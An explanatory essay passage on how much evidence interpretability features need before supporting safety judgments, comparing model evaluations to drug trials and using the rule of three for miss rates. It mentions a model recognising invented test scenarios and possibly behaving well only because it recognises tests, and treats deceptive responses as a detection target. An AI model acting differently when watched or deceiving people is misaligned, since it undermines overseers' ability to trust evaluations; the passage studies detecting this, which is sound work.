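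Drug trials also miss rare side effects. If none of 3,000 patients has a certain reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence. Regulators manage this risk by monitoring patients after a drug goes on sale and withdrawing it if necessary. This works because the harm appears one patient at a time, but a single failure of a very capable AI system might do too much damage for the same approach to work. Trials also keep patients from knowing whether they took the real drug, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised most of the invented scenarios as tests.

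### The evidence each judgment needs

How much a description has to prove depends on what people will do with it:

| Judgment | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Read this transcript first" | The feature finds more real cases per hundred transcripts than random choice, text search or a linear probe |
| "This response is probably deceptive" | Its rate of false alarms on ordinary use, its hit rate on new deceptive responses, and an estimate of how common deception is |
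| "The model behaves well because it recognises the test" | Suppressing the feature changes behaviour, random features don't have the same effect, and the feature predicts behaviour when nobody intervenes |
| "Suppressing this feature makes the model safer" | Less misconduct on realistic tasks at the strength used, and no new harm elsewhere |
| "The model did not deceive anyone, since the feature stayed silent" | Almost no misses on many kinds of deception, including kinds that people designed to avoid setting off the feature |

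The simulation score is most useful for the judgment in the first row, where it can help choose candidate features and a person reads whatever those features flag. For the other judgments, it can at most suggest which features to test.

Silence needs the most evidence. If a feature fires on all of $n$ deceptive responses in a test, its true rate of misses could still be as high as about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

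at 95% confidence. So 100 successes in a row leave room for a miss rate of 3%, and it takes 3,000 to bring this down to 0.1%. The formula assumes that the test responses are a random sample of the deception the model would actually attempt, and artificial examples can't guarantee that. Developers would also have to repeat the test whenever they train the model further. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training.
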